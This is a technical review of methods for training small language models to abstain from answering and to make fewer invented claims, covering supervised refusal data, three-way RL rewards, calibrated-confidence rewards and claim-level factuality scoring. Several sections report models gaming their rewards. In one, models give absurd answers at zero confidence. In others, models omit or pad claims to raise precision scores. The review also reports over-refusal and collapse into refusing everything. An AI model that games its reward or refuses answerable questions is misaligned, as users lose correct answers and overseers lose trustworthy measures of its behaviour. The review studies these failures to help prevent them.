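A developer can get part of the benefit without a probe. An and colleagues also tried keeping only questions for which ten sampled answers were all correct or all wrong. This method scored 76.2 on TriviaQA, about halfway between the basic procedure and GeoDe, and 60.0 on Natural Questions, also between the two. It requires ten answers per question but no access to the model's activations.

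After GeoDe training, which used no invented entities, Qwen3 8B declined 94.5% of questions about invented entities but only 67.6% of questions that contradict common sense about real things. An and colleagues suggest that familiar names create an illusion of knowledge. The gap is another reason not to judge refusal training by invented terms alone.

### How many refusals to include

An and colleagues varied the proportion of refusals in a training set fixed at 20,000 examples. Accuracy and the share of wrong answers both rose with the share of answered questions. The effect was strong on TriviaQA and SciQ (a set of science exam questions), where the models know many of the answers, and weaker on Natural Questions and SimpleQA.

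Changing the proportion of refusals therefore trades over-refusal against guessing, and no proportion tested eliminated both. The experiment doesn't support recommending a particular percentage. A developer should train versions with several proportions and compare them on the kinds of questions users will ask, including many that the original model could answer. If the chosen version loses too many correct answers, the developer should first try a smaller share of refusals.

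The proportions in other projects are not a good guide, because the researchers did not vary them. Zhu and colleagues used four refusals for every answer, while HypoTermInstruct made up 13% of a general instruction mix. In Phi-4's preference data, examples for hallucination and safety made up 1 to 5%.

### Rejecting words instead of questions

All these methods assign a whole question to one side or the other. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, build the option to abstain into the training objective instead. Their method, Seal, adds a special "reject" token to the model's vocabulary. When the model fails to predict the next token of the correct answer, Seal moves part of the target probability to the reject token:

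share moved = τ × (1 − p(correct token) / p(model's favourite token))

The cap τ was 0.5 in the main experiments. Suppose the question is who first walked on the moon, and the model gives "Yuri" a probability of 40% and "Neil" 10%. The reject token's share of the training target is then 0.5 × (1 − 10/40) = 37.5%, and "Neil" gets the remaining 62.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning would set the target for "Neil" at 100%, however low the probability the model gave it. Another term penalizes the reject token whenever the model's prediction is already correct, which keeps the model from rejecting everything.

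This requires no labeling of questions in advance, and because the target changes as the model learns, labels can't go stale. In normal use, the model never writes the reject token. The software considers eight candidate texts at a time and penalizes those in which the token had a high probability, which steers the model towards facts it is more confident about.

The table shows accuracy averaged over TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA (another set of short factual questions) and SimpleQA, calculated from the published results.

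| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Seal, training only | Seal, training and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 38.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 33.6% | 30.5% | 31.5% | 32.4% |

Huang and colleagues report that Seal improved short answers by an average of 8.59% across three models compared with ordinary fine-tuning. For Mistral, however, Seal recovered only part of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning. About half the gain for both models came from how the software chose between candidates. The other methods considered only one candidate at a time, so some of that half may be due to the wider search rather than the reject token.

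These figures measure accuracy on questions the models had to answer, so they show that Seal reduces the harm from unfamiliar training examples, not that it teaches refusal. Huang and colleagues tested refusal separately by letting the model write the reject token and replacing the unfinished answer with "I am not sure". In a sample of PopQA questions, the model gave the token a probability below 10% for 75% of the known questions and ranked it among its top three predictions for 78% of the unknown ones. Raising τ made the model decline more unknown questions but answer fewer known ones correctly. Seal did better than R-Tuning on both measures, though it had the same trade-off.

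## Rewarding correct answers, refusals and errors in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning scores the model's current responses, so it doesn't need refusal labels that can go out of date, but the developer has to set the rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. These rewards determine how confident a model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than refusing. Rewards that suit one small model can teach another to refuse everything.

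### The three-way reward

Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal *r*. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from answering and *r* from declining, so answering pays only when

p > (1 + r) / 2

With *r* = 0, the threshold is 50% and the average reward is the net score divided by 100. The threshold rises to 65% with *r* = 0.3 and falls to 25% with *r* = −0.5. At *r* = −1, a refusal earns the same reward as an error, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. Raising *r* raises the threshold, as does raising the penalty for errors under the t/(1 − t) rule.

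Most of the research on small models applies such rewards through *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same question, and training makes each response more or less likely according to how far its reward lies above or below the group's mean. (The method usually also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which doesn't change its sign.)

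For example, a group of eight responses might contain two correct answers (reward +1 each), five wrong ones (−1 each) and one refusal (reward r). If r = 0, the rewards add up to −3 and the mean is −0.375, so the refusal scores 0.375 above the mean and becomes more likely. If r = −1, the mean is −0.5, and the refusal scores 0.5 below it.

| Response | Distance from mean, r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = −1 |
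|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.375 | +1.338 | +1.5 |
| Refusal | +0.375 | +0.638 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | −0.625 | −0.663 | −0.5 |

If the proportions are reversed, with five correct answers and two wrong ones, the mean at r = 0 becomes +0.375 and the refusal's reward is below it. The same reward therefore encourages refusal on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourages it on questions it usually gets right, without anyone having to label the questions first.

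Comparing responses within the group also has two limitations. If none of the eight responses is a refusal, there is no refusal to reinforce, so a model that never declines may not learn to. If all eight are refusals, their rewards all equal the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so it may keep declining every time.

### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the reward with r = 0 on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions and two sets whose questions require combining several facts. For comparison, they trained versions with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with R-Tuning, and with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. For R-Tuning, they labelled a question "I don't know" only if the model had failed it 256 times in a row.

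The table gives averages over the four sets when the models answered from memory. The declined column is what remains after subtracting correct and wrong answers.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | −20.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | −50.3 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | −13.6 |
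| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | −26.7 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | +10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | −38.7 |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | −1.5 |
| Two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | −42.0 |
| Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | +5.7 |

Llama refused nearly as often after R-Tuning as after training with the three-way reward. But with the three-way reward it got 11 more questions per hundred right and 13 fewer wrong, so the improvement didn't come just from answering less. If the untrained Llama had refused more questions at random until it got only 20.5% of all questions wrong, it would have answered about 12% correctly, compared with 31% for the model trained with the three-way reward. By the same calculation, R-Tuning did no better than random refusal.

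The version trained with the two-way reward answered practically every question after otherwise similar training, so comparing it with the three-way version gives an idea of how much over-refusal remains. On CRAG, the two-way Llama got 42.8% right and 57.2% wrong, while the three-way Llama got 38.7% right and 16.3% wrong. If both versions had the same knowledge, Llama lost about 4 correct answers per hundred questions by declining and avoided 41 wrong ones. Qwen lost 10 correct answers and avoided 56 wrong ones. It would have got roughly 16% of its declined questions right, well below the 50% at which answering becomes worthwhile.

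Refusal also spread less to unrelated tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama declined 91% after R-Tuning but only 3% after training with the three-way reward, and it got 84.6% right, compared with 83.0% before training. (The last two figures, like the rest of the results from this study, come from models trained with web pages supplied alongside the questions.)

Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with *r* = −0.5, 0 and 0.5. It declined 15%, 24% and 34% of the CRAG questions respectively, and answered 27%, 19% and 16% wrongly. The net score was highest at *r* = 0, and Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward for refusal is best. But the net score subtracts one point for an error, so it favours *r* = 0, which sets the same threshold for answering. If an error instead loses three points, which matches *r* = 0.5, the model trained at *r* = 0.5 scores about +3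 per hundred questions and the one trained at *r* = 0 scores −2. A developer should choose *r* according to how much an error harms users, at least as a starting point.

The average net score fell from 25.6 to 23.2 when the model got an extra reward for refusing questions it had failed 256 times before training. Wei and colleagues attribute this to labels that became outdated as the model changed, the same problem that Zhu and colleagues found in supervised training. Preference optimization on a fixed set of pairs scored much lower, at −10.1. Renewing the pairs after each round raised the score to 12.6 by the third round, but it fell to −2.0 in the fourth.

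Two 3-billion-parameter models improved about as much as the larger ones on CRAG. Llama 3.2 3B's net score rose from 2 to 27, and Qwen2.5 3B's rose from 0 to 22. Accuracy rose from 47% to 49% for the Llama model but fell from 45% to 38% for the Qwen model. Both models could read the web pages, so the results are weaker evidence about questions they must answer from memory.

### Two small models with different rewards for refusal

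Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B at four values of *r*. The questions came from medical entrance exams and had four answer options plus a fifth, "I don't know". The researchers prompted the models to choose the fifth option unless they were certain of the answer.

| *r* | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / declined |
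|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

Granite declined 7% of the questions at r = −0.25, 78% at r = 0, and all of them at r = 0.3. Qwen changed far more gradually. Jha and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models tolerate rewards for refusal better, but two models from different families are weak evidence for that, and the models' accuracy is enough to explain the difference.

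A model with accuracy *a* that answers every question gets an average reward of 2a − 1. When Granite had to answer, it got 46.8% right, for an average reward of −0.06, so with a reward of *r* = 0 for declining, it gained by switching from answering everything to declining everything. Qwen got 67.5% right, for an average reward of 0.35, which is more than it could get by always declining even at *r* = 0.3. A developer can make this calculation before training. For a small model that gets 10% of hard closed-book questions right, 2a − 1 is −0.8, so declining everything is better than answering everything at any *r* above −0.8. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't mean training will always collapse. Llama's accuracy on CRAG was also below 50%, and TruthRL did not collapse.

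Granite's refusals at r = 0 weren't random either. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 48% to 71%, but it lost two thirds of its correct answers. No value of *r* improved Qwen's net score, which was 38.1 for the untrained model with the fifth option available and 37.7 for the best trained version. Training at r = 0.3 improves the score only if errors are penalized more heavily. With three points deducted per error, the score rises from about −17 to +17. The test had only about 100 questions, so a difference of a few points means little.

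Before training, Granite declined only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems, so there were almost no refusals for the reward to reinforce. If each sample has that chance of being a refusal, only about one in 400 groups of eight samples contains a refusal. After training at r = −0.25, the model declined none of the problems, although its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%.

To get more refusals into the samples, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on data in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". Reinforcement learning at r = −0.5 then gave 35% correct answers, 26% wrong answers and 39% refusals. Starting from R-Tuning instead gave 21% correct and 34% wrong, probably because about 60% of the responses after R-Tuning were refusals.

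They consider the random version a partial success, since it halved the untrained model's errors. However, the model that never declined had become much better at mathematics. If it had declined at random until 26% of its answers were wrong, it would still have answered about 50% correctly instead of 35%. Teaching refusal first solved the exploration problem, but the model lost more than it gained.

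R-Tuning also shifted the useful range of *r*. After R-Tuning, Granite declined 8% of the problems at r = −0.8, 44% at r = −0.5 and 81% at r = −0.25. A value that works for a model before supervised refusal training may be far too high afterward.

### Rewarding the reason for a refusal

A bare "I don't know" gives the user little to act on when the question lacks information. Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to decline such questions and say what is missing. One of their problems defines *x* and then asks for x² + y without defining *y*. A refusal is useful here only if it points out that *y* is missing.

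They first fine-tuned the model on 4,600 worked examples, then trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The model received a point for using the required format, plus the following rewards.

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", wrong or no explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
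| "I don't know", correct explanation | −1 | 1 |

A small grader compared each explanation with a reference. The next table gives results on a test of about 2,900 questions.

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
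| Supervised stage only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No penalty for declining answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Before training, the model declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. Afterwards it declined 68% of the unanswerable questions and only 20% of the answerable ones, so it had become better at telling them apart. The last column, which covers explanations, is the most convincing because correct explanations are harder to produce by refusing indiscriminately. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, explained 46.5% of the unanswerable questions correctly.

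Compared with the untrained model, the training preserved performance on answerable questions, as Zhai and colleagues say. However, the version trained without unanswerable questions scored ten points higher on answerable questions. Putting five examples in the prompt, without any training, achieved much of the improvement in refusal.

This reward teaches a model to spot defective questions, but doesn't reward it for admitting that a sound question is too hard. If a question is clearly sound, a refusal loses a point but a wrong guess doesn't. If *u* is the chance that the question is defective and *p* is the chance of answering correctly if it isn't, a refusal with the right explanation has a higher expected reward than a guess only when u > (1 + p)/(2 + p). Even when p = 0, the question must be more likely than not to be defective for refusal to be the better choice. This is the wrong incentive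 for closed-book questions, where a developer would need the three-way reward.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach is to train the model to answer every question and give a confidence score with each answer. The software around the model can then hide answers that score below a threshold chosen for the application.

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) have the model write ten answers to each question and label each one "sure" or "unsure", counting "unsure" as a refusal. A small language model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The model is rewarded for labelling an answer "sure" if at least five of the ten answers agree with it, and "unsure" if fewer than five do. If six answers name Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, the model should label Canberra "sure" and the other two "unsure". A single label for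 the whole question would treat all ten answers alike.

They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on ParaRel. The table shows R-Tuning's scores to the left of each arrow and their method's scores to the right. The scores are the same combination of two F1 measures that An and colleagues used for GeoDe.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (training set's own type) | 79.0 → 74.3 | 82.7 → 76.6 |
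| TriviaQA | 49.5 → 70.8 | 54.4 → 81.1 |
| Natural Questions | 43.5 → 61.3 | 38.7 → 66.8 |
| SciQ | 39.5 → 62.3 | 48.3 → 64.6 |

R-Tuning did better than the confidence reward on the kind of question it had trained on, but much worse on other kinds. On TriviaQA, R-Tuning reduced Llama's correct answers from 68% to 26%, while the confidence reward left them at 62%. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, since a version with one uncertainty label per question already scored 65.0 and 72.0 on TriviaQA.

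Repeated sampling can't detect misconceptions, so a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of ten earns the reward for confidence. An and Xu add a separate reward for correct answers, which discourages the misconception but doesn't remove the reward for confidence in it.

Rewards based on correctness avoid this problem. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the model states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and the reward, called RLCR, is

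correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 or 0. The squared term is the *Brier score*, an old measure of the quality of forecasts. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the best confidence to state is q = p, and the expected reward is then p². This grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving its most probable answer.

The first term, which rewards correctness, is essential. With the Brier score alone, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), while an absurd answer with zero confidence earns 0, as much as a correct answer with full confidence. Keeping the first term but replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score also fails, because at a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for an answer with honestly stated confidence and 0 for an absurd answer with zero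 confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and found that it does occur on ordinary datasets. They prove that the Brier term is safe only if it is weighted no more heavily than correctness. At twice the weight, a model's expected reward when it has a 25% chance of being right is 0.25 − 2 × 0.1875 = −0.125, so it again does better by answering nonsense.

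Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. The table compares RLCR with training that rewards only correctness. A discrimination of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measure | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: discrimination | 0.50 | 0.69 |
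| Six other sets: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other sets: calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Six other sets: discrimination | 0.50 | 0.68 |

RLCR improved discrimination as well as calibration, but the model rewarded only for correctness already contained some of the information needed for discrimination. On HotpotQA, the probability that this model assigned to the words of its answer had a discrimination of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. On the other six datasets, the same probability had a discrimination of only 0.60, so RLCR did improve discrimination there.

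Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same formula in a different way. They trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics problems. At first they put a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt and used it to set the penalty for errors. The model largely ignored the threshold and declined to answer too often, even when the prompt said that errors carried no penalty.

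They then had the model state a confidence and calculated its reward at every threshold *t* if it answered only when its confidence was at least *t*. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 2t − 1, which is the three-way reward with *r* chosen to give that threshold. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is 2q − q² for a correct answer with confidence *q* and −q² for a wrong one, which is exactly the RLCR reward. Training the model on stated confidence therefore trains it on all values of *r* at once, without asking it to follow an instruction about risk.

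On a set of very hard mathematics problems, discrimination rose to 0.90, compared with 0.79 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was slightly higher. Without further training, the model's discrimination on SimpleQA also rose, from 0.56 to 0.70, although its accuracy stayed at about 6%. Wu and colleagues describe this ability as a transferable skill that doesn't depend on factual knowledge.

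That seems right about the ranking, but the confidence figures were still far too high. With a cut-off at 50% confidence, the model either answered correctly or rightly declined on 54% of the questions. Since it could answer only about 6% correctly, it must have given wrong answers to at least 40%. A model that declined everything would have scored 94%. A developer who uses such a model for factual questions should set the cut-off using factual questions rather than trust the stated percentages.

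### How the same reward can add both guesses and knowledge

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, and research on its effects is mixed. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found that this training makes models answer questions that have no answer. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. Afterwards, the models declined to answer 0 to 9% of unanswerable questions in most cases, and never more than 16%.

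In one problem, the trained model was asked to find the number erased from a list of consecutive integers, given the average of the remaining numbers but not where the list began. It assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward.

| Model | Unanswerable maths word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Accuracy on GSM8K |
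|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

The three larger models learned to refuse but lost a few points of accuracy. The smallest barely learned to, perhaps because it rarely wrote a refusal that training could reward. The jump in refusals on factual questions may include a lot of over-refusal, which the tests could not detect because all the answerable questions were in mathematics.

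Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used much the same reward and found that it helps models recall facts. They trained three models on closed-book questions, told them to answer without reasoning first, and removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in training. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
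|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised accuracy on Natural Questions by at most three points. The models can't have learned the tested facts during training, so they must have already stored them. To measure how accessible each fact was before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to every question. Among Natural Questions items where a model's most probable answer had been wrong, training corrected about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples and 6 to 13% of those with none.

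After training, the model found the correct answer in one or two attempts as often as it had in 16 or 32 attempts before. With 256 attempts, it found the answer nearly as often before training as after. Training had made the model more likely to give correct answers that it previously produced only occasionally. This had little effect on SimpleQA, where the models rarely produce a correct answer at all.

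Other studies support this interpretation. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports that models that reason before answering recall facts better after reinforcement learning, but it doesn't separate better access from exposure to new facts. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) separates the two by training on rare facts, after which the model could produce common facts that it couldn't produce before.

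How much a developer gains from reinforcement learning probably depends on the starting prompt. In TruthRL, Llama before this training got 43.9% of Natural Questions right with a prompt that let it reason, almost as many as Yang and colleagues' version got after training. The comparison is rough because the graders and test questions may differ.

The models improved most from training on questions they had failed in all 128 samples. These questions made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone gave 83% of the full improvement, compared with 31% for questions the models usually got right. This is a problem for refusal training, because the filtering and labelling methods above would class most of these questions as unknown and pair them with "I don't know". A developer who wants both better recall and appropriate refusals should probably train for recall first, then work out what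 the model does and doesn't know.

The two findings don't conflict, because a single model can show both. With TruthRL's two-way reward, Llama's accuracy rose from 32% to 37%, its wrong answers rose from 53% to 63%, and its refusals disappeared. Abstain-R1 trained without unanswerable questions had the highest accuracy on answerable questions and declined almost no questions. When every training question has an answer and only correct answers are rewarded, a model can earn more reward both by making rare correct answers more likely and by refusing less. Tests of answerable questions show the gain in accuracy, but it takes unanswerable questions to show the harm from refusing less.

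To keep the gain without the drawback, the reward must score refusals above errors, and the data must include questions the model can do no better than refuse. Song and colleagues changed only the data. Refusals and errors on their answerable problems both earned zero, so training taught their models to recognize missing information but gave them no incentive to decline an answerable problem that was too hard. TruthRL changed the reward and needed no unanswerable questions, since every model gets some questions wrong.

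### Collapse into constant refusal

Rewarding refusal creates the opposite risk, that the model will refuse everything. Granite ended up declining every question when the refusal reward was r = 0.3. Its reward curve would have looked like a success, because refusing everything earned 0.3 per question while answering everything earned about −0.06. Once it declined in every sample, the rewards within each group were identical and provided no further learning signal.

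*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) derives such failures mathematically. It argues that the penalty many methods apply when a model drifts too far from its starting point can also fail as a safeguard. It notes that several earlier projects had reported an "abstention trap" or vanishing learning signals, but only as engineering obstacles.

Strict grading, like an excessive *r*, can make a model decline too often. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with simple rules, Llama declined about 96% of the CRAG questions and got almost none right, probably because the rules rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. If a model is right 60% of the time but the rules accept only two thirds of its correct answers, it appears to be right 40% of the time, and at *r* = 0 declining has a higher expected reward than answering.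 Yang and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem when requiring an exact match cut the gains on Natural Questions from 13–16 points to 1–4.

A developer can usually detect a collapse early by tracking more than the average reward.

| Quantity to track | Model is learning to choose | Model is collapsing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on questions it answered reliably before training | Stay rare | Rise with all other refusals |
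| Accuracy on attempted questions | Rises as coverage falls | Stays flat as coverage falls |
| Groups in which every response is a refusal | Mostly questions it always failed | A growing share of all questions |
| Average reward | Rises above *r* | Levels off at *r* |

Wei and colleagues found that refusals became more common during training in groups with only wrong answers and refusals, and rarer in groups with at least one correct answer. This is the desired pattern, but dividing groups by whether they contain a correct answer is a little too simple, because training can still reward refusal in a group with two correct answers, as the example with eight responses showed. It is better to separate groups with more correct answers than wrong ones from the rest.

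If refusals start to rise everywhere, the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint, lower *r* and read a sample of the answers that the grader rejected. In Abstain-R1, a penalty for declining answerable questions cut such refusals from 36% to 20%. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that use a search engine. It bases each question's refusal reward on the model's accuracy before training, and lowers the reward when the refusals in a batch suggest a collapse.

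*TIAR* (2026) also varies the reward with difficulty, on the grounds that a fixed threshold of 50% treats all questions as equally hard. That argument is doubtful, because the harm an error does to the user doesn't depend on how hard the question was. A varying reward may still help the model keep learning, as long as the developer judges the result with a fixed penalty for errors.

Training on stated confidence avoids this problem more directly, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* recommends a fix of this kind. The model attempts every question during training, so its answers continue to earn different rewards, and the developer can later change the confidence cut-off for refusing without retraining.

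## Reducing invented facts in long answers

One grade is enough to reward a short answer that makes a single claim, but a biography or report makes dozens of claims, some true and some false. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tested Qwen3 4B on LongFact, a set of questions that require long factual answers. About 90% of the model's claims were correct, but only 38% of its answers contained no error. With a single strict grade, an answer with one wrong date scores the same as a completely invented one, while with a lenient grade the wrong date goes unpenalized.

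### Scoring claim by claim

Most tests of long answers follow a method that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 with FActScore, a test based on biographies.

1. A language model splits the answer into claims with one piece of information each. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes three claims.
2. A search program retrieves passages that bear on each claim.
3. A second model labels each claim as supported or unsupported by those passages.
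4. The score, called *factual precision*, is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

SAFE (2024) extends the method to other subjects by using web search, and VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that a search could verify. Checkers that compare a claim with a user-supplied document work in much the same way.

The labels are less certain than the scores suggest. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Checking the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points. Comparing two versions of a model therefore requires using the same evidence and the same grader for both.

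*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) applies claim-by-claim scoring to conversations. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A language model playing the user asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims. The checker opens the cited pages and PDFs, while SAFE reads only search snippets. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the checker grades whole responses instead. On about 120 claims, the checker agreed with human annotators on 88% of the decisions about content, and SAFE agreed on 82%.

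In the results published in February, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60% without web search and 30% with it. The rate was 72% for GPT-5 and 85% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in that family. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of GPT-5-nano, and the table includes no model known to have fewer than ten billion parameters.

Outside programming, errors became more common in later turns, and 3 to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared. A model's earlier answers are part of its input, so it can base further claims on a source it invented.

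### How leaving things out raises the score

Suppose a small model writes a biography with ten claims, of which six are supported. The supported claims cover six of the twelve important facts that a complete biography would include. The table compares this answer with three ways of rewriting it.

| Version | Claims | Supported | Precision | Supported claims ÷ 10 | Important facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
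| Original | 10 | 6 | 60% | 60% | 6 of 12 |
| Without the four unsupported claims | 6 | 6 | 100% | 60% | 6 of 12 |
| Only the two safest claims | 2 | 2 | 100% | 20% | 2 of 12 |
| Unsupported claims replaced by true but irrelevant ones | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 6 of 12 |

All three rewrites have perfect precision, but only the version without the unsupported claims is clearly better than the original. Deleting claims at random would leave precision at 60% on average. A rise in precision therefore shows that the model can distinguish some of its safe claims from its risky ones, but it doesn't show how many true claims the model left out.

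The second-to-last column is a simple measure of completeness: the number of supported claims divided by a fixed number *K*, here 10, and capped at 100%. VeriScore combines it with precision in a harmonic mean called F1@K, which gives the two-claim answer a low score but the padded one a perfect score. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead measures recall against a set of facts drawn from documents about the question, as in the last column, and both answers score low. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) points out that even a list of facts can't express their order or grouping.

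In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues check five randomly chosen claims per response, partly so that models can't improve their scores by writing less. This gives long and short answers similar weight, but a model that makes only its safest claims will still have a lower hallucination rate.

In an extreme case, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with FAITH, a method that uses short factual questions, and the model's biographies shrank from about 28 claims to an average of 0.6. Precision rose from 35% to 37%, while F1@K fell from 0.37 to about 0.04.

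### Rewarding whole answers

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian and colleagues had a model write several answers to each prompt, scored the answers claim by claim with FActScore, and used preference optimization to make those with higher precision more likely.

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, simplify the signal to one label per response, factual or not. They start with ordinary preference pairs and reverse the preference wherever the preferred response is the less factual one. They then give extra weight to pairs whose two responses have different labels. They tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the hallucination rate of Qwen3 8B fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. One label per response is easy to produce, but it doesn't identify which claim was wrong.

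In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning with an even simpler rule. A response earns 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in it and 0 otherwise. They took the prompts from real conversations with chatbots and stored up to ten web pages for each prompt in advance. During training, Qwen3 32B checks the whole response at once for contradictions with the most relevant passages, which made training two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

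The table shows their results for Qwen3 8B. They chose answers of similar length for the preference pairs so that the model wouldn't just learn to write less. WildHallucinations is a second set of prompts for long answers, and AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness.

| Training | Unsupported claims, biographies | Unsupported claims, WildHallucinations | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 |
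| Preference pairs ranked by VeriScore | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 |

The VeriScore reward reduced errors almost as much as the binary reward but made the model much less helpful. The model trained with VeriScore learned to add safe generalities and irrelevant facts, because an extra true statement can raise a VeriScore average but not the binary reward.

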